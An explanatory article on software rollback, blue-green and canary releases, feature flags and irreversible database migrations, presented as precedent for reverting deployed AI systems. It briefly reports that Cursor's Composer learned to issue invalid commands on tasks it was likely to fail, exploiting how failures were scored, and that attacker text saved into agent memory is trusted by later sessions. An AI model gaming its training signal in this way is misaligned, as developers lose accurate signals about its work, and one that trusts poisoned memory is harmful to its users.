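# Software rollback and irreversible database migrations as precedents for reverting AI systems

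## What does it mean to roll back a system that keeps state?

In software engineering, a rollback returns a system, or one part of it, to an earlier version. When a new release turns out to be faulty, teams put the previous one back and look for the fault afterwards. This works well for programs that store no data, but most programs that people rely on do store data, and restoring last week's program does not restore last week's data. Companies that run AI systems face the same difficulty with more kinds of state, because an AI system's behaviour depends on its trained weights, notes from earlier conversations and whatever the system has already done.

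Code is the instructions that programmers write. State is everything else a running system has stored that affects what it does next, such as customer records, shopping basket contents or a list of who is logged in. State can change with every request, while code changes when a programmer edits it. A version is the code as it stood at some moment, usually numbered, and engineers archive old versions so they can retrieve any of them. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* defines a deployment as the step that takes a software environment from one version to another. A rollback is the same step in reverse. Teams usually roll back to a known-good version, an earlier one that they tested in use and keep for this purpose.

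Rolling back can fail even when both versions work correctly. Amazon gives the example of a new version that starts compressing data before saving it to disk. Once it has saved some compressed data, rolling back is no longer an option because the old version can't decompress that data. An old version can also do damage without crashing. If the new version has added a field to each customer record, and the old one drops fields it doesn't use, the old version will erase the new field the next time it saves the record.

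### McKinley's cache

The software engineer Dan McKinley built an example of this kind of failure with two short scripts and a cache, a fast store where a program keeps copies of values it would otherwise fetch from a slower database.

Version 1 of the script prints the value stored in the database under the name "a", which is 1. The script first looks for the value in the cache. It finds nothing there, so it fetches the 1 from the database, saves a copy in the cache, converts the value to a whole number and prints it. The cache is a separate program, so it keeps running and keeps its contents after the script stops.

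Version 2 adds a function that saves a new value, first to the cache and then to the database. By mistake, it tries to save the letter x. The cache accepts any text, so it stores x. The database accepts only numbers, so the script tries to convert x into a number and crashes. The database still holds 1, but the cache now holds x.

The team now rolls back to version 1, which is exactly the script that worked before. The script finds x in the cache, so it never checks the database, which still holds the correct value. It tries to convert x into a number and crashes with the same kind of error as version 2.

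McKinley concludes that the rollback button "is a lie". A running web application is not self-contained, so it has no version to return to, only a current state. That state, as McKinley describes it, includes the code and everything the code touches: databases, caches, users' browsers and other copies of the program running at the same time. A team can restore the code on its servers but can't undo what that code has done to the rest, so McKinley prefers rolling forward, which means fixing a fault by releasing a new change.

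The example is contrived, as McKinley says. It is also mild, because a cache holds only copies. The team could have emptied it and let version 1 refill it. If the x had reached the database, there might have been no clean copy to refill the cache from.

Amazon has had the same problem but draws a more hopeful lesson, that engineers can design for safe rollback and test it before each release. Its engineers install the new version on about half of the machines in a test environment, then on all of them, and then roll it back, watching for errors at each stage. The team behind DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, does similar tests because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release (quoted in Willison, 2022).

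These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's guide assumes that both versions work as intended, and its tests check whether they can run side by side and read each other's data. McKinley's version 2 is faulty and stores a wrong value where version 1 will read it. A compatibility test offers little protection against such a fault if it appears only in use.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

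A chatbot that users see as one product has at least five parts, with different authors and histories: the weights, the system prompt and settings, the serving software, the external memory, and the effects the system has already had on the world.

**Weights.** A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. A training program sets the weights automatically. In outline, it runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls short of what the developers want, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have done better, and shifts the weights a little in that direction. It repeats this with many examples, and whatever the model learns from any one of them is spread across a great many weights.

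*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes an unusually fast version of this at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with its coding model, Composer, and turns the users' reactions into scores. It uses the scores to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, then tests the new model and releases it if the results are good. Each round takes about five hours.

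Training of this sort can also instil unintended habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Those examples therefore never received a bad score, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor could not fix this by deleting a line of code, so it began to count invalid commands as failures and let further training remove the habit.

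Weights usually change more slowly than this. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A new release doesn't have to be trained from scratch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial training.

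A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, which a developer can store like any other file. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping a model does not require running it for the public. Anthropic still retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, because keeping each model publicly available costs money. The pledge also binds only Anthropic. Jackson and colleagues do not say how long Cursor keeps a checkpoint once a newer one has replaced it.

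A model's weights have features of both code and state. They are state because they are stored numbers rather than written instructions, but a developer can replace the whole set at once, like a version of a program.

**System prompt and settings.** The system prompt is text that a model's operator places before each conversation. It contains instructions on how to behave and facts such as the names of current products. Anthropic writes the one for its Claude apps and updates it periodically. Anthropic's *System prompts* has several dated entries for some models, though it publishes only one of the versions in use. Settings are choices such as how long the model reasons before it answers. System prompts are short texts and settings are single values, so old copies take almost no storage.

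Anthropic made two such reversals in the spring of 2026 in Claude Code, its programming agent (a model that acts through tools, such as editing files or running commands). On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users found Claude Code less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction by April 20.

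**Serving software** is the code that runs the weights on computer chips, sends each request to a suitable machine and picks the next word from the probabilities the model calculates. Engineers write this code and change it often. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how changes on August 25, 26 and 29, 2025 each made Claude's answers worse for some users. One caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions. Another exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the software sometimes left out the most likely next word when choosing.

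According to Anthropic, only infrastructure bugs were to blame, so restoring an older checkpoint would not have helped. The company instead rolled back changes to its serving code. On September 2 it rolled back the change that caused the stray characters, and on September 4 it began rolling back, in stages, the change behind the compiler fault. The August 29 change had worsened an older routing error, and in the worst hour 16% of requests to one model went to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic fixed the routing error by releasing corrected code.

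Faults in the software around a model can also destroy state. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

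**External memory.** Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so the model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. External memory lets it keep information in notes, records and indexes that it reads and writes outside the weights. The model writes to this memory through tools. It produces text in a certain form, which the surrounding software treats as a command, such as saving a note to a file. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text.

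Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system that stores an agent's memory as a folder of up to 2,000 text files. When a session begins, the software adds a description of the folder to the system prompt. The agent opens the files it needs and edits or adds others, and several sessions can share one folder. Later sessions treat what they find there as trustworthy, and Anthropic warns that this includes any text an attacker has tricked an agent into saving. Every edit creates a version, which may disappear after 30 days, although the most recent versions are kept longer. There is no restore command, so to roll back a file, a developer retrieves the old text and saves it as a new edit.

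ChatGPT can save a memory when a user asks it to or without being asked, and a newer form of the feature continually updates a summary of what seems relevant. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, version history for saved memories is available depending on the user's plan and platform. Deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that keep state between tasks. They count permissions, login credentials and lists of unfinished work as state, as well as memories. Of the 435 works they classified, 200 dealt with writing state and 27 offered any way to roll it back. They describe the collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. In response to the objection that most of what agents store is disposable, they argue that overwriting a stale note is good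 enough for short-lived state, but not where an agent both keeps the state and acts on it in ways that matter.

**Effects in the world.** An agent can send a message, make a payment, delete a file or create a record in another company's database. Each action may add to these effects, and there is no earlier copy of the world to restore. Ding and colleagues point out that such effects often have no literal undo, because the agent does not own the thing it has changed. Even the easiest reversal leaves them in place. When Anthropic removed the word limits from Claude Code's prompt, the code the agent had written in the previous four days did not change. These effects matter to any rollback because the system starts its next task with the file still missing and the payment already made.

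For each of these parts, a team that wants to go back has to check whether the old version still exists and whether it can work with what people and programs have written since. McKinley's version 1 still existed, but it crashed on the first value it read. An old checkpoint can likewise remain intact on disk while its successor adds entries to the folder of notes that the old checkpoint would have to read.

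## How do blue-green deployment, canary releases and feature flags make a release reversible?

Rolling back is slow if a team has to find, install and start the old version while users wait. Blue-green deployment, canary releases and feature flags avoid this delay by keeping the old version in place alongside the new one, so the team can go back by redirecting users or changing a setting. The techniques differ in how many people encounter a fault before anyone notices it, and in how much of a release the team can withdraw at once.

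### Blue-green deployment

A team using blue-green deployment keeps two production environments, blue and green, that are as alike as possible. Each has its own servers and software and can handle real users. According to *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), while blue is live, the team puts the new version on green and does its final tests there, then switches the router so that all incoming requests go to green. Blue stays idle with the old version still on it, so the team can switch the router back if the new version has problems.

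Switching the router between environments redirects requests but does not move data. If each environment has its own database, blue's will lack every order that customers placed while green was live. A team can avoid this by sending each transaction to both environments, or by running the application in read-only mode around the time of the switch, so that some faults appear before anyone saves new data. If the two environments share one database, blue has the orders, but a change to the database's structure can prevent it from reading what green wrote.

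Quick rollback is also temporary. Once green is stable, the team uses blue to prepare the next release, so the old version is no longer on standby. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, blue-green deployment also uses twice the resources of a more traditional deployment.

A bigger weakness is that everyone gets the new version at once. A serious fault affects all users until someone switches back. Subtle faults are hard to detect because the team can only compare the new version with the old version's earlier performance. In Google's example of a Monday release, the error rate may differ from Sunday's simply because people use the service differently at weekends.

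### Canary releases

In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. The team installs it on a few servers that have no users yet, then routes some users there, perhaps a random sample or the company's own staff. It compares errors and response times on those servers with those on the remaining servers, which serve as the control. If the new version looks healthy, the team adds servers and users until everyone has moved, then retires the old version. If it doesn't, the team routes those users back to the old version, which *Canary Release* (2014) recommends as the whole rollback strategy.

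A canary release limits the damage from a faulty version in proportion to the traffic that version receives. In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. A rate that low may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in service-wide monitoring, so the team has to record errors separately for each version.

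Faults in the new version still affect the users in the canary. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) treats a canary as a controlled experiment that engineers should stop as soon as the evidence suggests the new version is worse. An ordinary significance test allows for only one look at the data, and an engineer who repeats it every minute will eventually get a false alarm by chance. The paper therefore uses sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks.

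A canary also requires both versions to run at the same time, and they can interfere with each other. Amazon describes servers that send one another a signal every five seconds to show they are working. If a new version sends it every ten seconds, the old servers treat the new ones as down and close the connection. Amazon splits such a change into two releases. The first makes every server accept the longer interval, and the second starts using it. A faulty canary can also write shared data that makes the old version fail, so a comparison between the two may show little difference. Google therefore advises checking both against fixed targets.

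Rerouting users doesn't repair such data, just as restoring the old script didn't clear McKinley's cache. The same goes for queued requests and half-finished work, which Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, also counts as state in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*. A canary limits the corruption if it catches the fault early, but even a 5% canary can damage any user's records if it has write access to a shared database.

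### What a canary can miss

Some faults are too rare for a small canary to meet. Suppose a fault occurs with probability p on each request, independently of the others. The chance that one request passes without trouble is 1 − p, and the chance that n requests all do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 100,000 and the canary handles 50,000 requests, the chance of at least one failure from this cause is about 39%, so the canary will more likely than not finish without one. The table assumes a service that receives 1,000 requests a minute and sends 5% of them, or 50 a minute, to the canary.

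| Fault rate | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 requests | Requests for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | almost 100% | 14 | under a minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | about 3,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | about 300,000 | about 4 days |

*Canary Release* suggests that a canary should finish in minutes or hours, which is usually too short to reveal the rarest of these faults. That fault would cause about 14 failures a day if it were released to everyone.

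The formula also overstates the chance of catching a fault, because a fault can occur in the canary without anyone recognising it. If the old version already fails on 1 request in 10,000 for other reasons, an engineer should expect about five failures in 50,000 requests anyway, and one more will not stand out. Requests also aren't fully independent. A fault may affect only people with a certain browser, and 50,000 requests from a few hundred users are a poorer sample than 50,000 from different people.

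A larger canary helps with rare faults but not with a fault that cannot occur until later. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on a failure of this kind. On May 29, 2025, Google added new checks to Service Control, the program that determines whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. Google released the code region by region and saw nothing wrong, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came on June 12 and contained blank fields. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. In the formula, p was zero throughout the rollout, so no value of n would have revealed the fault.

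Even a much shorter delay can outlast the checks. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a network that carries web traffic to customers' applications, releases configuration changes in stages and tests its servers' health at each one. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe how a bad configuration passed every stage on October 29, 2025. The servers crashed afterwards, when they cleaned up memory they no longer needed. By then the system had saved the bad configuration as its "last known good" one, the copy it keeps for automatic rollback, because the configuration had passed the checks.

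Among other repairs, Microsoft made the servers finish all processing of a new configuration before they report success, so that such a fault now shows within ten seconds. It also slowed the rollout from between five and ten minutes to about 45 minutes, which means customers wait longer for a change to take effect. Even the slower rollout is too short to catch some faults. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* mentions faults that take several days to appear. Brooker adds that elapsed time is an imperfect measure, because waiting reveals nothing if nobody uses the new version.

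A canary can also miss faults that happen early and often if nobody measures them. Google recommends choosing a few metrics for a canary, perhaps no more than a dozen, because each extra one needs maintenance and can raise false alarms. For its example service, which supplies product prices, it prefers response time and the codes that show whether a request succeeded. If a new version returned the wrong price promptly and with a success code, both metrics would look normal however long the canary ran. Similarly, Anthropic did not notice the harm from the word limit in Claude Code's system prompt until it ran a broader set of tests.

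Teams can at least find out which of their checks work. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a system that scores every health check on how often its alarms were correct and what share of real faults it caught. These scores can only include faults that somebody eventually discovered.

### Feature flags

A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs. Programmers leave the old code in place and add the new code beside it, and the program runs the new code if the flag is on and the old code otherwise. They release the program with the flag off, so at first nothing changes for users. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) follows an imaginary team that turns a flag on for its own staff, then for a random 1% of users as a canary, and finally for everyone. When the team trusts the new code, it deletes the old code and the flag.

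Someone can reverse the change by turning the flag off. This is more selective than a router switch because it withdraws one feature and leaves the rest of the release in place. It can also be faster, depending on where the setting is stored. Hodgson prefers to keep most flags in files alongside the code, where they go through the same tests, but changing one then usually requires a new deployment. For flags that operators need in an emergency, he recommends a store they can edit while the program runs. A few of these are long-lived "kill switches", such as one that removes product recommendations from a shop's home page when traffic is heavy.

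The old code must keep working for as long as anyone may want to return to it, so Hodgson advises testing a release with its new flags on and again with them off. The flag must also guard every entry point to the new feature, and *Feature Flag* (2010) warns that programmers sometimes forget one. Turning off a flag, like switching a router back, does not undo changes to data. If the new code has stored records in a new format, they remain after the flag is turned off, and the old code will have to handle them.

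In its report on the June 2025 failure, Google blames the lack of a flag on the new quota checks and argues that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, wonders how Google can know this, since the fault stayed hidden for two weeks in real use. He calls such a fault a land mine because a staged rollout finds it only if something triggers it during the rollout. His doubt seems justified, since turning on a flag for a few internal projects would have exposed the fault only if someone had also given those projects a policy with blank fields.

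Google's "red button" for switching off the new checks worked, but not instantly. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the switch everywhere within 40. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Switching something off is itself a change, and it can run code that nobody has run before. On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for other websites, were gradually rolling out a security improvement when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't work with it. They didn't need the tool, so they disabled it with a kill switch. They had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule, which runs a further set of rules. The program skipped the rule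 correctly, but a years-old bug then made it fail when it tried to read the rule's missing results. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

The security improvement was going out gradually, while the kill switch took effect on every server within seconds. Cloudflare reports in *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of its repairs, that it can now release such control settings in steps too, with health checks and automatic rollback. Releasing a kill switch in steps gives up some of the speed that makes it useful. That seems sensible for turning off an idle testing tool, but less so for turning off something that is already doing harm everywhere.

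### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete release, and an attempt to roll it back made matters worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program called SMARS that took customers' orders and, where necessary, split them into smaller ones to send to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different place in SMARS, so Power Peg would no longer stop sending orders if it ran. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

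In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. Starting on July 27, Knight installed it on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. An order carrying the flag would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The staged installation gave little of the protection of a canary release, because the program the code was written for had not yet opened. When orders with the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth sent out smaller orders continuously. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails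 that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which the SEC states "worsened the problem". This brought Power Peg back on those servers, and because customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that activated it, the seven servers began to behave as the eighth had. The old version had seemed safe for years only because no orders were using the flag, and the rollback did not change the incoming orders.

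Disconnecting the eighth server would have stopped the unwanted orders, and installing the missing code there would have removed their cause. According to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance for its staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. No version of the code could undo the trades already made. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

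The SEC concludes that double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure. Amazon's engineers take that precaution. During one large change to the company's DynamoDB database, the engineer in charge confirmed that every server had the new version before continuing. jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post, instead calls the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure. A double-check would probably have saved Knight on August 1, but the rollback would have remained just as dangerous. If all eight servers had received the new code and Knight had then withdrawn it for an unrelated reason while flagged orders were coming in, all eight would have run Power Peg.

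## Why can some database migrations not be undone?

A database usually keeps its records in tables, with a row for each customer or order and a column for each fact about them. The schema defines the tables' columns and the type of value each column holds. A migration changes the schema, the data stored under it, or both. Blue-green deployment and feature flags keep the old code on standby, but if a migration has since changed the records, the old code may not find the data it needs. Whether a team can restore the records depends on how much of the original information the migration kept.

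### The condition for a lossless rollback

Let f be the migration, which turns an old record x into a new record f(x). To undo it, a team needs a reverse script g that recovers the original:

g(f(x)) = x for every x in the table.

Such a script exists only if f never turns two different records into the same one. If f does, g receives the same input for both and must return the same output, which is wrong for at least one of them.

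Suppose a shop stores first and last names in separate columns and decides to keep only a full name. The customer ("Mary Ann", "Smith") becomes "Mary Ann Smith", and so does the customer ("Mary", "Ann Smith"). No script can reliably split the name again, because the new record doesn't show where the first name ended. *Project Cambria*, an essay from the software research group Ink & Switch, uses the same case as an example of a change that works reliably in only one direction. The shop can still split every name correctly if all its customers' first and last names are single words, so before migrating it could count the full names with more than two words to see how many customers would be affected.

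A reverse script must also handle every record that people write after the switch. Ink & Switch built a task tracker in which each task was either complete or not. A later version replaced this with three statuses: to do, in progress and done. The migration turns "not complete" into "to do" and "complete" into "done", and a script can reverse that for every old record. But then users start marking tasks as "in progress", which the migration never produced. The sensible choice is for the reverse script to turn this into "not complete", but if the team later upgrades again, those tasks will come back as "to do". Avoiding this loss would also require f(g(y)) = y for every new record y, which is impossible here because three statuses don't fit into two.

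### Dropped and added columns

Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, lets programmers write a forward and a reverse script for each migration. In an example from *Irreversible Rails Migrations*, a developer's blog post, a migration removes a column of users' eye colours. According to the post, programmers normally include the column's type in the command so that Rails can recreate the column in a rollback. The recreated column has the right name and type but no eye colours. The rollback finishes without an error, which could mislead a team that checks only whether the script ran.

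When a migration destroys data, the Ruby on Rails guide *Active Record Migrations* tells programmers to make the reverse script stop with an error. In the guide's example, the migration deletes every tag that no page uses. The reverse script only reports that it can't recover the deleted tags, and the programmer has to handle the rest by hand.

Some migrations are meant to delete data permanently. In the blog post's hypothetical example, a company discovers that it has been storing a column of user data that it shouldn't have. The company doesn't want a routine rollback to restore the column, so its programmers prevent the reverse script from running.

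A backup taken before the migration would still contain the eye colours. Restoring the whole backup would also undo every order and address change made since the backup, so the team would do better to copy back only that column. Users who signed up after the migration would still have no eye colour on record.

Adding a column is the opposite case. The reverse script deletes the new column, which restores every old record. No data is lost if the script runs an hour after the migration, when the column is still empty, but a month later it may delete thousands of entries that users have made.

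Many migrations are harmless to undo at first, but undoing them does more harm as people use what was added. *Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) counted 211 changes across 171 versions of the Wikimedia database schema. About two-thirds were of this kind: 95 added a column and 42 created a table. Another 21 dropped a column, 10 dropped a table, and 37 only renamed something, which is easy to reverse. The paper suggests that simple changes dominate partly because databases give little support for more complicated ones.

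### Expand and contract

A team can keep the old data until nobody needs to undo the migration. In the expand and contract method, the team adds the new structure beside the old one, copies the data across, switches readers to the new structure, and deletes the old one last. Until that deletion, the database holds both the original data x and its converted form f(x), so the reverse script only has to pick out x.

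The method also solves a timing problem. Barnett points out in *Backward compatible database changes* that a team can't switch its program and its schema at the same instant, and that migrating a large table can take more than a day. For much of that time, the program has to work with a half-migrated database.

Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) applies the method to splitting a Name column into FirstName and LastName. The table lists the six phases and what a team would have to do to reverse each.

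| Phase | Change | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add empty FirstName and LastName columns | Delete the empty columns |
| 2 | Save every new or edited name in both forms | Restore the old program and clear the new columns |
| 3 | Backfill the new columns from Name | Clear the backfilled values |
| 4 | Read names from the new columns | Restore the program that reads Name, which is still up to date |
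| 5 | Stop writing to Name | Rebuild Name from the new columns, then restore the program that writes both |
| 6 | Delete Name | Recreate the column and rebuild its contents as far as possible |

A backfill rewrites existing records into a new format. It comes after phase 2 so that names users edit during the backfill are saved in both forms. Microsoft recommends updating rows in batches of, say, 1,000, because one large update can lock the table and delay other work.

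A team reversing phase 2 can easily forget to clear the new columns. Microsoft's backfill script only fills in rows where a new column is empty. Suppose the team goes back to the old program but leaves the new values in place. A customer then changes her name, and the old program updates only Name. When the team tries the migration again, the backfill skips her row because it already has values, so the new columns keep her previous name.

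During these phases the team needs Name in order to roll back, so the program has to keep it correct. Microsoft's sample code for phase 2 appears to update Name incorrectly. It builds Name from the stored first and last names before replacing them with the new ones, so Name would always be one edit behind. Once the program reads only the new columns, the team may not notice the error until it rolls back.

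A reversible migration can also produce wrong data. Microsoft's sample script splits each name at the first space, so "Mary Ann Smith" becomes "Mary" and "Ann Smith". Joining the two parts restores the full name, but if her first name is Mary Ann, the new columns are wrong. Microsoft simplified the script for the example and warns that real names are hard to split because of compound surnames, single-word names and other conventions. Barnett advises checking the migrated data before phase 4, because after that users will see any mistakes.

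Microsoft calls deleting the Name column in phase 6 the irreversible step, but some of the loss starts earlier. From phase 5 onward, the column becomes out of date whenever a customer changes her name, and it holds nothing useful for new customers. A reader of Microsoft's article pointed out that if the column requires a value, the database may reject new customers.

In this example the team can repair Name after phase 5, because joining two names is easy. If the migration went the other way, from two columns to one, the team would have to split every full name that customers had entered since phase 5, and it would sometimes guess wrong. The point of no return would be phase 5 for those customers, and phase 6 for customers whose names were already in the old columns and hadn't changed.

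Before deleting a column, a team has to find out whether anything still uses it. Reports, exports and scheduled jobs may read the database without going through the main program. Barnett suggests renaming the column first, so that a forgotten program fails but the data survives. Microsoft advises against a similar method, withdrawing permission to read the column, because the team would discover the forgotten program by causing an outage. It prefers monitoring the database's records of recent queries. These won't reveal a report that runs once a year, so it seems sensible to monitor them for a while and then rename the column. If something breaks, the team can undo the renaming in moments, unlike a deletion.

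### Two-phase deployment

Expand and contract temporarily stores the same information twice. A team can instead store each record once and update its programs to read both formats. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, calls this two-phase deployment. Its example is an imaginary service whose many servers save data as XML and need to switch to JSON, another text format. If the team switched in a single release, the first updated servers would write JSON while the others could still read only XML.

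The team therefore adds support for reading JSON before the program starts writing it. Version 1 reads and writes XML. Version 2 still writes XML but can read both formats. If version 2 has a problem, the team can safely return to version 1, because the program has not written any JSON yet.

Once version 2 is on every server, the team waits, usually for a few days, to be reasonably sure it won't need version 1 again. A server that missed the update would fail as soon as it read a JSON record, so AWS checks every server.

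In the second phase, the team releases version 3, which writes JSON. If version 3 is faulty, the team can go back to version 2, which can read everything version 3 has written, but it can't go back to version 1. AWS stresses that a team can roll back either phase, but not both.

Records written before the change are still in XML, so every later version has to read XML too. The team can remove XML support only after a backfill has rewritten every old record as JSON.

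The steps are ordered so that every running reader can parse every format it may encounter. The team therefore changes readers before writers when migrating, and writers before readers when rolling back, so that no server is still writing JSON when others can no longer read it. Rolling back in this order would still leave JSON records in storage. To return all the way to version 1, the team would first have to run a reverse backfill that converts those records to XML.

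AWS also stores a format version number with the data and measures how often its programs read and write each version, which helps operators trace errors. A simple addition may not need two phases. Where feasible, AWS designs its programs to keep fields they don't recognise when they save a record, so that an old version of a program won't erase what a new one has added.

### Testing the way back

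Amazon tests its rollbacks in advance, a practice it calls upgrade-downgrade testing, because engineers can easily miss an incompatibility when they read code. Each stage, from the first partial upgrade to the full rollback, lasts long enough for every function and background job to run at least once. Testers create and read records throughout, because otherwise the new version might not write anything in its new format before the rollback, and the test would pass without checking whether the old version can handle that format.

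AWS describes two test environments that failed to reveal faults. One had a single server for each service, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time. The other had several servers, but the testers updated them all at once to save time. Amazon now tests with several servers per service and updates them as it does in production.

*Deploying large scale distributed systems* (2022), a blog post, describes how testers check DynamoDB upgrades and rollbacks. They set up a full cluster configured like the real one, upgrade one storage server and run their tests, then upgrade the others and run the tests again. They then roll back one server and test, and roll back the rest and test once more. Rolling back one server first shows whether a server running the old version can work alongside servers running the new one, as it must partway through a real rollback.

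### Evidence from failed upgrades

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 reported failures in eight open-source systems that spread data or computing work across many machines. Of these, 44 were in the database Cassandra and 38 in the file system HDFS. It included only failures caused by upgrading, not bugs that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version.

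In 63% of the failures, the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data passed between them. Of these cases, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved network messages, so incompatible stored data caused roughly 38% of all the failures. Another 33% happened because the upgrade interfered with the system's normal operation. In one case, a server took longer to upgrade than a normal restart takes, so a client program permanently marked it as bad.

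Upgrade failures were unusually serious. They affected all or most users in 67% of cases, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Of the 112 upgrade failures with enough information to tell, 70 were discovered only after release.

Some incompatibilities began with very small changes. HDFS, for example, identified storage types by their position in a list. When developers inserted a new type in the middle, every later type moved down by one, so the same number could refer to different types on old and new servers. In about a third of the incompatibilities, the new version could read the data but interpreted it incorrectly.

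A fault in an upgrade can also persist in stored data. In one case, an upgraded version of HDFS read the old description of the file system but failed to build an index that the new format needed. It then saved a new description without the index. HDFS later failed to load this description, and all the files were lost. Zhang and colleagues warn that rolling back may not easily repair such damage. They cite Dropbox, which lost data in a 2014 upgrade and took about two days to fully restore its service.

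The study can't show how often a rollback works because, as it notes, teams that solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported the problem. The sample also comes only from open-source systems, and companies' internal systems may fail differently.

The study's findings suggest that testing for upgrade failures is practical. None of the failures needed more than three machines to reproduce, and almost 90% did not depend on precise timing. More than 80% occurred between consecutive versions, so a team could look for most of them without testing every pair of versions. But Cassandra had upgrade tests, and users still found close to 80% of its upgrade failures after release. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. The tool tests three ways of upgrading but not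 rolling back, which Amazon does test.

*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) generates new tests automatically instead of relying on existing ones. It found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of HDFS and the databases Cassandra and HBase. Six of the bugs crash the whole cluster, and four lose or corrupt data. Such bugs are rare, with about one reported per system each year, and can be very hard to find.

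A known Cassandra bug shows why. A user drops the last column of a table, then upgrades from version 2.2 to 3.0 while some of the column's old values are still on disk. The new version skips a dropped value but doesn't update its record of how far it has read. If the row also ends exactly where a block of the file ends, a request for one row returns two. The fault appears only after the upgrade, which may come long after the user dropped the column.

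### Translating in both directions

Programmers usually write forward and reverse migration scripts by hand. Herrmann and colleagues built InVerDa, an extension to ordinary databases that generates both scripts from one description of the schema change. InVerDa also lets several versions of a schema stay in use at once, and changes to data made through any version are visible in the others.

The example used for InVerDa is a task manager that stores an author, a description and a priority for each task. A phone app needs only the author and description of the most urgent tasks. The developer describes the new schema in a short script, and InVerDa generates the translation between the two schemas in both directions. When someone adds a task in the app, it also appears in the original table with priority 1. For a later version of the task manager, three lines of script replaced 359 lines of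 handwritten database code.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that data survives a round trip in either direction, so g(f(x)) = x and f(g(y)) = y. InVerDa achieves this even for changes that would normally lose information, because it saves that information in extra tables. If a developer drops the eye colour column, the existing colours stay in the database for as long as the old schema remains in use. Users who sign up through the new version never enter a colour, so the developer has to supply a formula that makes one up to keep the old program running.

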